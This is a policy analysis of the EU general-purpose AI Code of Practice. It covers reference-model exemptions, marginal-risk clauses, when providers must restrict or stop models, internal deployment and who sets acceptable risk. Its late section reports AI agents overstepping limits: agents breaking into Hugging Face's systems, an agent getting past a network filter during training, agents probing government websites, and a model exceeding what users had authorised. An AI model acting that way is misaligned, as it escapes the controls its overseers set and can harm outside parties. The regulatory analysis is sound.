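To pass the differences test, the provider must not know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher.

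The provider must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" in the benchmark and differences tests, and when it judges whether it knows enough about the reference model. This margin accounts for missing information and measurement error. The safety margin is hard to reconcile with the benchmark test's "negligible" margin, which allows small differences.

Suppose a new model and its reference model each solve 38% of 400 hacking tasks. If the two results are statistically independent, the new model's true success rate could easily be five points higher than the reference's. For the provider to be 95% confident that the new model is no better, it would have to score at most about 32%. Few providers would expect to meet this standard on every benchmark. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, and providers should do this anyway.

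Requiring every score to be equal or lower also penalises thorough testing. If two models are equally capable, the new one has roughly a one in four chance of scoring no higher on both of two independent benchmarks, but only about a one in 1,000 chance on all of ten. Allowing a margin for negligible differences improves these odds, but a provider could also improve them by running fewer benchmarks. It should therefore choose the benchmarks and the margin before it sees any results.

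### Which duties fall away

| Duty | What the provider may skip | When |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Independent external evaluators | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Free access for independent evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The model has the status for the risk in question |
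| Regular updates to the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | The update every six months for its most capable models | The model has the status for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Publication | The model has the status |
| Public summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | Publication | All the provider's models have the status |

A model qualifies as similarly safe for one risk at a time. Measure 7.6 specifies that it needs this status for every risk, but Measure 10.2 does not. A provider whose model is similarly safe only on manipulation could therefore argue that it need not publish anything about cyber offence. That reading would be hard to defend, because the Code's recitals require signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

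The rest of the assessment still applies, including the acceptance criteria. The Model Report must also justify the choice of reference model and explain how the new model passes the tests.

So the status mainly reduces outside scrutiny, which leaves fewer people able to notice if the comparison is wrong. The AI Office seems interested in this area. Its first formal requests for information asked about external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

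### Equal scores with a new tool or a weaker filter

Suppose a provider's reference model can run code in a closed workspace, and the provider wants to release a smaller model that can also use the internet and connect to other computers.

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model, closed workspace | New model, with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 71% | 68% | 69% |
| Programming | 64% | 64% | 66% |
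| One-hour hacking tasks | 55% | 52% | 61% |
| Eight-hour hacking tasks | 38% | 36% | 47% |

The provider has tested the wrong version of its new model. In the closed workspace, the model scores no higher than the reference on any benchmark, but Appendix 2 requires the provider to run the benchmarks under the Code's normal evaluation rules, which means giving the model the tools it will have in use. Under the glossary, a comparison between models refers to a single version of each, and a model with different tools is a different version. The version for sale scores 47% on the eight-hour tasks, so it fails the benchmark test.

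If the hacking tasks were self-contained, internet access might not raise the scores, and the provider would have to rely on the other two tests. The list in the differences test leaves out affordances, the Code's term for features of a model's setup such as its access to tools. A new tool can still count, because the test also covers any other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher. The scenario test probably covers the tool too, since a model that can reach other computers could carry out an attack itself, while the reference could only help a criminal prepare one. The European Commission has also said in preliminary guidance on AI agents that providers' risk management must consider how autonomously a model works and what tools it can use.

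A lower price can raise the risk without changing a model's benchmark score, so it is easy to miss. If the new model costs a tenth as much to run, a criminal can make ten attempts for the price of one and is much more likely to succeed at least once.

A weaker safeguard also doesn't change the benchmark scores if the provider tests both models with their safeguards off. Suppose two equally capable models are in Tier 2 of the earlier cyber example. The reference model's filter stops nine in ten criminal groups, which leaves 0.005 attacks a year, half the provider's limit. Customers complained that this filter blocked legitimate security work, so the provider gave the new model a looser one that stops seven in ten. That leaves 0.015 attacks a year, which is three times the reference model's rate and above the limit. The new model fails the differences test and would also fail the acceptance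 criteria.

This works only if the provider knows the new filter is weaker, because the differences test covers only "known" differences. The provider still has to test its safeguards, but the status means it no longer has to use external evaluators, who might find a weakness it missed. A provider that has changed its safeguards would do better to keep the external evaluators for that risk, even if it believes the change made no difference.

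### When the reference loses its status

If researchers find a way past the reference model's filters and the provider can no longer regard that model's cyber risk as acceptable, the model stops being a safe reference. The provider then loses the basis for its lighter duties on every newer model that relied on that reference. It has six months either to find another reference that each newer model matches or to complete everything it skipped.

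Six months is a long time to leave a model on the market without external testing, but that deadline applies only to the testing. If the newer model has the same weakness, its justification no longer holds, and the provider must update its Model Report within a reasonable time and take measures to bring the risk back to an acceptable level.

The weak point is that the provider usually decides whether a model no longer qualifies as a reference, and it has a reason to delay that decision, particularly if several of its other models depend on the same reference.

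### Small increases over a chain of models

Because the provider may disregard minor increases in ability, the risk could gradually rise if each new model became the reference for the next. Suppose a model solves 38% of the eight-hour tasks and each successor solves two percentage points more. The provider could plausibly call each increase minor, but the sixth successor would score 50%, where Tier 2 begins in the earlier example. If the provider compared that successor with the original model, it could hardly call the 12-point increase minor.

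The Code does not expressly forbid such a chain, and the wording of Appendix 2 supports two readings. A reference model released since July 2025 must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". On the strict reading, a model that skipped external evaluation because of its status hasn't done that. The six-month rule supports this reading. It requires a provider whose reference model no longer qualifies to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the same process, which implies that the process was incomplete without them.

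On the looser reading, a model has completed the process once its provider has taken every step that applied to it. Appendix 3.5 exempts similarly safe models from external evaluation, so a provider that uses the exemption has still followed the rules. The strict reading is more convincing because it better fits the six-month rule and the Code's purpose, but the AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance.

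Even on the looser reading, a chain would not get a model past the acceptance criteria, because a model that reaches 50% is in Tier 2 whatever its reference was. But perhaps nobody outside the company would have tested any of the six models, so the provider's own errors would have had longer to build up. The AI Office can look for chains because each Model Report has to justify the choice of reference. It could ask which externally tested model the chain started from, and how much the newest model differs from it.

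### Marginal-risk clauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

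Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, before the company rewrote it. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind makes a narrower comparison of this kind when it allows for matching other companies' security.

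A clause in a voluntary policy does not by itself count under the Code, because the acceptance criteria belong in the Framework. A company that wants to use a marginal-risk clause for a model in the EU should put the clause in the Framework and explain why using it keeps the risk acceptable.

The AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses with signatories at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. According to the European Commission, the signatories set up the Taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reported the Office's position that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

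The German trade publication Digital Magazin, which dates the Office's report on the meeting to 3 August 2026, gives a stricter account. It says that pointing to a competitor is not enough. A provider would have to document which competing model it is using for comparison and which tests it is still carrying out, and the Office could reject the evidence. Some of this may be the magazine's interpretation, as neither of CADE's two summaries of the meeting includes it. Digital Magazin adds that the Office has not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

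The summaries also differ on what the clauses permit. CADE's first summary describes a company advancing its models' capabilities in response to competitors, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a company changing its approach to safety. The difference matters because a company could respond to a competitor by building a more capable model and still keep all its safeguards.

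It is unclear how binding the Office's position is. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should interpret the Code in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act, but remarks at a meeting may not amount to guidance. Still, a signatory that used such a clause routinely would now struggle to claim that it didn't know the Office's view.

### The case for counting only the added risk

Safeguards block legitimate users as well as criminals, and blocking criminals achieves little if they can already get the same help elsewhere. Strict companies may also lose customers to careless ones, which could leave more people using less safe models. Digital Magazin similarly says that one provider can hardly maintain stricter standards alone without losing market share.

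The Code accepts this reasoning in one place. Under Commitment 6, a provider does not have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. A thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

This exemption works because it is narrow. Anyone can check whether the stronger model's weights are public, and once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot take them back. The exemption also covers only security, so the provider must still have safety mitigations such as filters. But the text does not specify which capabilities matter, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology.

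A competitor's closed model is a much less reliable baseline. Suppose a competitor's model has no safeguards and adds 0.05 attacks a year because all 50 criminal groups in the earlier example use it. If a new, equally capable model reaches only those groups, it adds no attacks, and its provider could argue that filters would make no difference. But if only 35 groups were using the competitor's model and the new model reaches the other 15, it adds 0.015 attacks a year, which is above the limit. And if the competitor later withdraws its model or adds filters, all the groups can move to the new model, which then accounts for the full 0.05.

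So a provider that relies on a competitor's closed model should list these changes in its Model Report among the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

### Evidence about a competitor's model

Even the first step, showing that a competitor's model is as dangerous, is difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Office holds providers to their own definitions of safety, which "are not easily comparable".

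A company could test the competitor's public version, but the results might mislead in either direction. If the competitor's filters block the tests, the company learns little about the underlying model. If the tests elicit harmful output, the company still doesn't know whether the competitor would catch a real criminal by monitoring accounts. Appendix 2 avoids most of this problem by requiring detailed knowledge of the reference model. A marginal-risk claim needs at least as much evidence, because it leads to weaker safeguards and not just less outside scrutiny.

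### Why the total can still grow

If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can point to the other and claim that its own model adds no risk, and neither takes responsibility for the harm. Digital Magazin describes this danger as a race to the bottom.

The total can also rise when every company does its calculation honestly. Suppose six companies release equally capable models without safeguards, one after another. Eight criminal groups use the first model. Each later model attracts all the groups already using the earlier ones, plus eight new ones. If each group adds 0.001 attacks a year, every company can say it has added only 0.008, which is below the limit of 0.01. By the sixth release, 48 groups are using these models and the total is 0.048 attacks a year, nearly five times the limit. All 48 groups use the sixth company's model, but the company counts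 only eight of them.

The wording of Measure 4.1 leaves some room for this kind of counting, because it refers to systemic risks "stemming from the model". A provider could argue that an attack does not stem from its model if the attackers would otherwise have used another one. But if they did use its model, it is odd to say the risk comes from elsewhere. The argument would also let every company in the example deny responsibility for the same attack.

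A stricter clause could require the company to estimate the combined risk from all comparable models and to relax its safeguards only if that total was acceptable. This would keep the six companies' combined risk from reaching five times the limit. But a reckless competitor could push the total over the limit by itself, and the careful companies would then have to keep their safeguards even where these no longer prevented any attacks.

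## Deciding to proceed, restrict or stop

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the model's risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must first take "appropriate measures" to make them acceptable and keep them that way.

### The decision step by step

A provider can work through the measure as follows:

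1. Check the finding on each identified risk and on the overall risk. If any of them is unacceptable, go to step 4.
2. Ask whether any of these risks is likely to become unacceptable soon. If so, go to step 4.
3. Proceed. Before a release, give the reasons in the Model Report.
4. Limit the model's availability as far as necessary, by holding it back, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it.
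5. Add safety or security mitigations.
6. Identify and analyse the risks again, make a new finding and return to step 1.

The Code does not define "soon" in step 2. In the earlier cyber example, the provider's limit was 0.01 additional attacks a year. Suppose its model is at 0.008 and the provider plans a price cut in two months that would probably double the number of criminal groups using the model. If the safety margin does not allow for the price cut, the model passes step 1 and fails step 2. The provider would have to postpone the cut or strengthen its filters before going ahead.

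The AI Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall are written for AI systems but transfer easily to models. A withdrawal stops a product already in the supply chain from reaching more customers. A recall takes the product back from the people who have it, or disables it. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can do either quickly, but neither is possible once the weights have been published. The only reliable option in step 4 for an open-weight model is therefore not to release it, so the provider should be more certain that the risk is acceptable before release.

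The measure does not rank these options. Suppose researchers publish a jailbreak that defeats the filters on the Tier 2 model from the cyber example, and the estimated harm rises from 0.005 to 0.05 attacks a year. The provider could withdraw the whole model or switch off its advanced cyber functions for everyone except vetted customers. Switching off those functions might bring the risk back below the limit within hours and would leave most customers unaffected.

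Either way, the provider needs a new finding. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, which is a long time to leave a vulnerable model in use. But the provider can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that still hold, so in this case it would mainly need to test whether the restriction works.

A provider could also withhold a model only from the EU. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it on the EU market, so a model sold only in the United States is generally outside the rule. Withholding a model from the EU does little to protect people there from cyberattacks, which criminals can launch from anywhere. The developer also has to clearly and unequivocally rule out distribution and use in the EU. Otherwise, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if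 another company builds the model into a product outside the EU and sells that product in the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market and the original developer is its provider.

### Whether the rule can halt training

The first sentence of Measure 4.2 covers "development", but the restrictions it then lists all concern the market, and none requires a provider to stop a training run.

There is a fairly strong case that the rule covers training. The list follows the words "in particular", so providers may have to take "appropriate measures" that are not on it. The first recital of the Code says that providers should manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The European Commission's guidelines say that this life begins with the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities, and that assessment and mitigation should continue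 from then on. Article 55 itself refers to risks that stem from a model's development.

The main argument against reading the Code as barring development without an acceptance finding is that the full assessment, which produces the finding, is compulsory only before a model goes on the market and when certain later events occur. If a provider needed the finding to develop a model, it would have to stop every training run on the first day, when there is hardly anything to test, and the drafters can't have meant that.

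A sensible middle reading is that a provider must stop training if the training itself poses an unacceptable risk and nothing less would make that risk acceptable. A model in training has no customers, so most of the ways it could cause harm do not exist yet. The remaining risks are that someone steals it or that it causes damage while using tools during training.

The cyber example can be extended to theft of the model's weights. In that example, a Tier 3 model would add one attack a year if 50 criminal groups could use it without safeguards, and a Tier 2 model would add 0.05. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that thieves take the weights and pass them to all 50 groups.

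- For the Tier 2 model, the risk from theft is 0.05 × 2% = 0.001 attacks a year, a tenth of the limit. Training can continue.
- For the Tier 3 model, it is 1 × 2% = 0.02, twice the limit. The provider would have to halve the chance of theft just to reach the limit, and if it could not do so, it would have to stop.

Under this reading, a provider does not have to stop training just because the finished model would be too dangerous to sell. It can finish the model and keep it secure, or add safeguards later. But step 2 still applies, so if the model is in Tier 2 today and will probably reach Tier 3 next month, the provider has to improve its security before then or pause the run.

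The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's training compute before the large run begins. A provider whose estimate is above the Act's threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and the Code then gives it four weeks to confirm its Framework. The provider should therefore have acceptance criteria within about six weeks of the estimate, which may well be before training ends. If the lighter evaluations that Measure 1.2 requires during development then reveal a problem, the provider may respond with a full assessment. The provider largely decides how worrying the results must be before it does so.

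Company practice does not go quite this far. Google DeepMind's security condition for further development covers theft but not model misbehavior during training, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development only at its Critical level.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it, and some models may never leave the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this internal deployment. He notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a METR estimate from May 2026 that the best internal models were, on average, about two months ahead of the best public ones.

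Internal use matters most when a company uses its strongest model to help build the next one. A mistake or sabotage in that work could carry over into later models, and the company may give the model access to its code, computing power and safety systems.

ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation that took part in the drafting process, criticises the Code on this point in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It argues that the risks of internal models can "escape" through leaks, misuse by insiders, poor safety protocols or tests too narrow to reveal what would happen in the real world. It also objects that the Code does not require reporting on a specific model before deployment, apart from notifying the AI Office of training runs.

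The Code partly addresses the use of models inside the company. Its glossary defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so Measure 4.2 applies when a company's own staff use the model. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. It also requires providers to protect unreleased weights, screen staff who could get access to them, and run models in sandboxes (closed environments) so that they cannot copy themselves out, and its definition of insider threats includes AI models.

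ALLAI's complaint about reporting is largely right for internal use but wrong for models that a company releases, because the Model Report is due by the time a model goes on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for six months without sending the AI Office any account of its risks. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, but the Office gets this information only when the model is about to go on the market. If the model is never put on the market, the Office may not get the information at all.

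Two other protections start late. Independent evaluators do not have to test a model until the full assessment, and post-market monitoring begins when the model goes on the market. The duty to report serious incidents, however, covers the model's whole life. If an internal model broke out of its sandbox and attacked another company, its provider would have to report the attack, but the report would come after the harm.

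It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal models, and Pistillo sets out arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, but for AI systems it also covers "putting into service", which can include a company's own use. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

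The argument that Pistillo finds more persuasive on the other side relies on recital 97 of the Act. Suppose a provider builds its new model into a coding agent and lets its engineers in Paris use it:

1. The agent is an AI system, because it combines the model with software and tools that let it act.
2. By giving the agent to its engineers, the company has arguably put that system into service in the EU.
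3. Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as being on the market once the provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
4. The duties for models, including those in Article 55, then apply.

Few companies would get much use from a powerful model without connecting it to other software, so this argument would cover most internal use in the EU. It is less clear that the argument would cover use by engineers in San Francisco.

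However, recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. Correspondingly, the Commission's guidelines list the use of a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service as an example of placing it on the market. So the question is whether using a model to build the next one is essential to selling the next one. A company has a decent argument that it isn't if its engineers could easily do without the model, but not if it has handed much of its research over to the model.

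This uncertainty affects the Code too. Its glossary adopts the Act's definitions and gives them priority, so a signatory could argue that a research model still in the laboratory is not yet a "model" under Measure 4.2. The argument is weak for a model that the company later releases, because the Commission treats every stage of development as part of the same model. It is stronger for a model that the company never intends to release, and outsiders would know least about such a model.

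California's SB 53 is clearer on this point, expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The Code could address the problem by requiring a short report before a company begins internal use of a model that has reached a new tier.

### What the provider must write down

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to explain the decision to proceed. The explanation has to cover:

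- why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins;
- the conditions, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them, under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how the provider made the decision, and whether outside actors, including independent evaluators, influenced it.

In the cyber example, the conditions follow from the provider's estimate for its Tier 2 model. The justification fails if more than 20% of the criminal groups get past the filters or more than 100 groups use the model.

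A condition like "a material change in the threat landscape" would be almost useless, because the provider could always claim that the change was not material. The 20% figure is much better because the provider can test it every month and the AI Office can ask for the results.

The provider's description of how it made the decision should at least identify who decided and what evidence they had. Commitment 8 of the Code encourages providers to give the job of monitoring systemic risk to an executive who is not also responsible for research or products. Knowing whether that executive agreed with the decision would be useful, but Measure 7.2 does not require the report to record disagreement.

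Outside input can include a government's advice or an evaluator's test results. The provider only has to report whether such input affected its decision, so it can answer that it received none. That answer would look odd if independent evaluators had spent a month testing the model.

The provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but must then supply an interim report without delay. The interim report must include everything Measure 7.2 requires, including the provider's reasons for going ahead, but the details of its tests can wait for the full report.

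These rules leave much less of a record when a provider decides to stop. A model that never reaches the market needs no Model Report, so the AI Office may receive no explanation of why the provider abandoned it. Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep track of key risk management decisions and give the Office this information on request, but the Office has to know what to ask for. This is a pity, because a provider's reasons for rejecting a model would reveal a lot about which risks it considers unacceptable.

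### What reopens a decision

A decision to proceed is valid only while its justification holds. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines.

| What happens | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The justification weakens, for example because a condition listed in the report has come true | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report | A "reasonable amount of time" |
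| The provider deliberately changes the model, for example by adding a tool | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Six months pass, and the model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report | Every six months |
| A serious incident occurs in which the model was involved | Report the incident, and update the Model Report if the incident undermines the justification | Two to 15 days for the first incident report |

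The grounds for an update include events outside the provider's control. Better testing methods may show that the original tests missed something, or customers may start using the model in unexpected ways. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model also counts, even if another company developed it. For example, if a competitor's agents break out of a test environment, a provider with a comparable model should check whether its own justification still holds.

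The deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm. The provider has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

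Providers are supposed to notice smaller problems through post-market monitoring. Examples in Measure 3.5 include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) where available. They may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Independent evaluation is useful because a company has little reason to search hard for evidence that it should withdraw its own product.

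Providers do not have to make the six-month update for similarly safe or safer models, for models that have not changed since the last report, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for unchanged models is a little generous, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous when criminals learn to use it better. The provider itself would then have to notice the increased danger and update the report on other grounds.

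The vague deadline in the first row of the table matters more, because a provider that takes three months to reassess a model could claim that its old finding remains valid in the meantime and keep selling the model. Step 2 of the decision limits this tactic, since a provider with strong evidence of a problem can usually foresee what the new assessment will find. If a jailbreak lets 60% of simulated attackers past the filters and the justification allowed for 20%, the provider can tell without a three-month reassessment that the risk is unacceptable, and it should restrict the model before finishing the report.

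### Restrictions and pauses in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back advanced models in 2026, and OpenAI also stopped some of its training. These decisions resemble the options in Measure 4.2, but both companies already had their own safety policies, so the resemblance does not prove that the Code influenced them.

Restricting access is the second option in the measure's list, and Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. The model also illustrates why internal use matters, since its system card (the document in which a company describes a model and its tests) is among those Pistillo cites as discussing internal deployment.

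OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI explained the restriction through its own framework. Under the Code, it would also need to show in its Model Report that the refusals are reliable enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

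OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a company can halt development. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

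A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

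This is roughly what a provider should do on the middle reading of Measure 4.2. The danger came from the training itself, and the pause mainly affected work in which the models could act on the outside world. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had got out. A provider that had found the risk unacceptable in advance would have had to add the safeguards before starting the run.

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what its users had authorised. If OpenAI had classed this as an unacceptable loss-of-control risk, Measure 4.2 would have required it to hold the model back. Because the model did not go on the market, OpenAI did not have to send the AI Office a Model Report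 on it. The rule on internal use would still matter if staff went on using the model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Eight days before that report, the AI Office had briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, on recent technical developments. According to Uuk, these included incidents and the automation of AI research, so the Office is at least following the internal uses that the Code leaves largely unreported.

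## Should providers set the acceptable level themselves?

The main objection to Commitment 4 is that it lets companies judge their own products. The argument has four premises:

- The provider writes the acceptance criteria, applies them to its own model, and earns money if the model passes.
- The Code contains no outside standard of "acceptable" against which anyone could check the criteria.
- Nobody can compare the levels that different providers set, so an unusually lax one does not stand out.
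- Where the Code does refer to a standard, it is often "best practice", which means whatever providers accept among themselves.

If these premises are all true, a handful of companies decide how much risk everyone in the EU has to bear. Each is at least partly true, but the Code's other duties limit a provider's freedom to set the level, and the alternatives also have problems.

### A judge with a stake in the answer

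Because systemic risks threaten people who never chose to use the model, ALLAI thinks their acceptability "should not be determined by commercial actors", least of all by companies that have shown little concern about the disruption they already cause. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the problem comes from the Act itself, which delegates key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private actors.

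In the earlier cyber example, the Tier 2 model without safeguards adds 0.05 attacks a year at €1 billion each, an expected annual loss of €50 million. Safeguards reduce that loss to €5 million. Suppose they cost the provider €15 million a year in staff and lost customers. Society as a whole would benefit from them, because they prevent €45 million of expected damage, but the provider pays for them while the benefit goes to potential victims. A provider that considered only its own accounts would prefer to skip them, and could try to justify this by setting its limit at 0.05 attacks a year instead of 0.01. Liability and reputation give providers a reason to keep the safeguards, though it is hard to know how strong a reason.

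The usual reply is that providers know most about their models. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, found this assumption behind the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which did not yet have rules for general-purpose models. The proposal mostly left developers to assess whether risks were acceptable, on the theory that they had more expertise than a public authority. The paper calls this approach paternalistic because experts decide on behalf of citizens. It points out that judging acceptability means making a value judgement, and that political theorists have argued that knowing more should not entitle experts to more say.

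That distinction weakens the argument from knowledge. A provider knows best what its model can do and how often its filters fail, so it makes sense for the provider to estimate the risk. But knowing the model doesn't make the provider's engineers any better qualified than anyone else to decide whether society should tolerate one extra billion-euro attack per century.

Measure 3.1 of the Code lists surveys, community consultations and interviews with lay people as possible ways to gather information about a risk, but no measure requires a provider to consult anyone about its acceptance criteria.

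Independent evaluators have a similar role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives them a key part in the assessment used to decide whether a model may go ahead. They must be financially independent of the provider, so they are a check on a company that understates its model's abilities. But an evaluator who finds that the model solves 47% of the hacking tasks has no say in whether the tier should begin at 40% or 50%.

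CSET offers a better defence. It accepts that providers choose their own risk level and that commercial interests could make them less cautious. But it argues that because providers have to define the criteria in advance, they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This argument works well for a provider whose Framework is a year old and whose model falls in the middle of its tiers, but less well for a first Framework, which may be only weeks old, or for a model that has passed the top tier.

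### No outside standard of "acceptable"

The Code's glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria in the Framework that signatories use to decide whether the risks are acceptable. This is circular, since any criterion a provider uses for that purpose qualifies. Gasiola's legal summary, *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the standard as providers' "own pre-determined acceptance criteria".

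Elsewhere in the Act, public bodies decide much more about which risks are acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the legislature and the Commission define the risk levels for AI systems from the top down. The Act bans some practices as unacceptable and treats minimal-risk uses as acceptable without further measures. The acceptability test in Article 9(5) applies only to the high-risk group between them. The Act has no similar list of banned models.

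Defenders of the Code reply that there is no agreed method for setting a numerical limit, and there is good support for this. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, finds that no major framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify it. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face argued that only cyber offence, among the four specified risks, was concrete enough to measure and mitigate, so developers could not prove that they had dealt properly with the other three. It wanted the drafters to take those three off the compulsory list.

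Even for cyber offence, it would take a long time to confirm a strict limit from experience. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* years, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n* a year. A provider would therefore need about 300 years without an attack caused by its model to show that the rate is no more than 0.01 a year. It has to rely on modelling instead, which involves guesswork.

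But this explains only why the estimates are uncertain. No method could produce the limit, because a limit reflects how much harm people are willing to tolerate. Regulators in other industries also had to choose their limits, often with imperfect evidence. The lack of a method is a reason to be modest about any limit, but it does not show that the provider should choose it.

Defenders also argue that fixed limits would soon be out of date. Martino Lena, who otherwise criticizes how much the Code leaves to providers, agrees that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target because the technology changes so fast. This is a strong argument against fixed capability thresholds. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four to six months, it grows 16-fold to 64-fold in two years, the longest the AI Office should wait between reviews of the Code. A top tier set at eight-hour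 hacking tasks would be useless long before the next review. A limit on harm would stay useful much longer, since a billion-euro attack will be about as bad in two years as it is today.

ALLAI argues that all systemic risks are inherently unacceptable, and that the Code adds a category the Act does not contain, models with several tiers of "acceptable" systemic risk. Taken literally, the first claim conflicts with the Act, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm and allows companies to sell models "with systemic risk" as long as they assess and mitigate that risk. If any systemic risk were unacceptable, nobody could sell a model in this class, and Article 55 would have nothing to regulate.

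ALLAI also raises a more specific objection that is harder to dismiss. It sees no reason, other than purely commercial ones, for a company to release a model that has shown it can ease the development of chemical or biological weapons, evade human control or enable large cyberattacks. The Code's answer is that safeguards can keep users from reaching those abilities, but this answer fails almost completely for a model with published weights.

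ALLAI also fears a "sliding scale effect", in which companies gradually accept more risk. It does not explain how this would happen, but repeated small changes could cause it. If a provider loosened its limit by 25% at each annual review, it could defend every step as a small correction, and after five years the limit would be about three times as high. The changelog would record each step, but nothing in the Code requires the provider to compare its current limit with its original one.

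The main obstacle to a lax limit is the provider's duty to justify its criteria under point (3) of Measure 4.1. A company that accepted one engineered pandemic per decade would fail this test whatever method it used. The duty is much less useful for choosing among limits that reasonable people might defend, and those can differ widely. In the survey cited earlier, limits on the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people differed by a factor of 100,000.

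None of the defences justifies letting the provider leave its limit unstated. A provider that cannot estimate cyber risk to within a factor of ten can still write down how many attacks it would tolerate. The AI Office could then dispute that number much more easily than the word "acceptable".

### Levels that nobody can compare

If every provider publishes risk tiers in its own terms, an outsider cannot tell whether one company accepts ten times as much risk as another. Companies then lose much of the reputational benefit of being strict, and the AI Office has more trouble spotting outliers.

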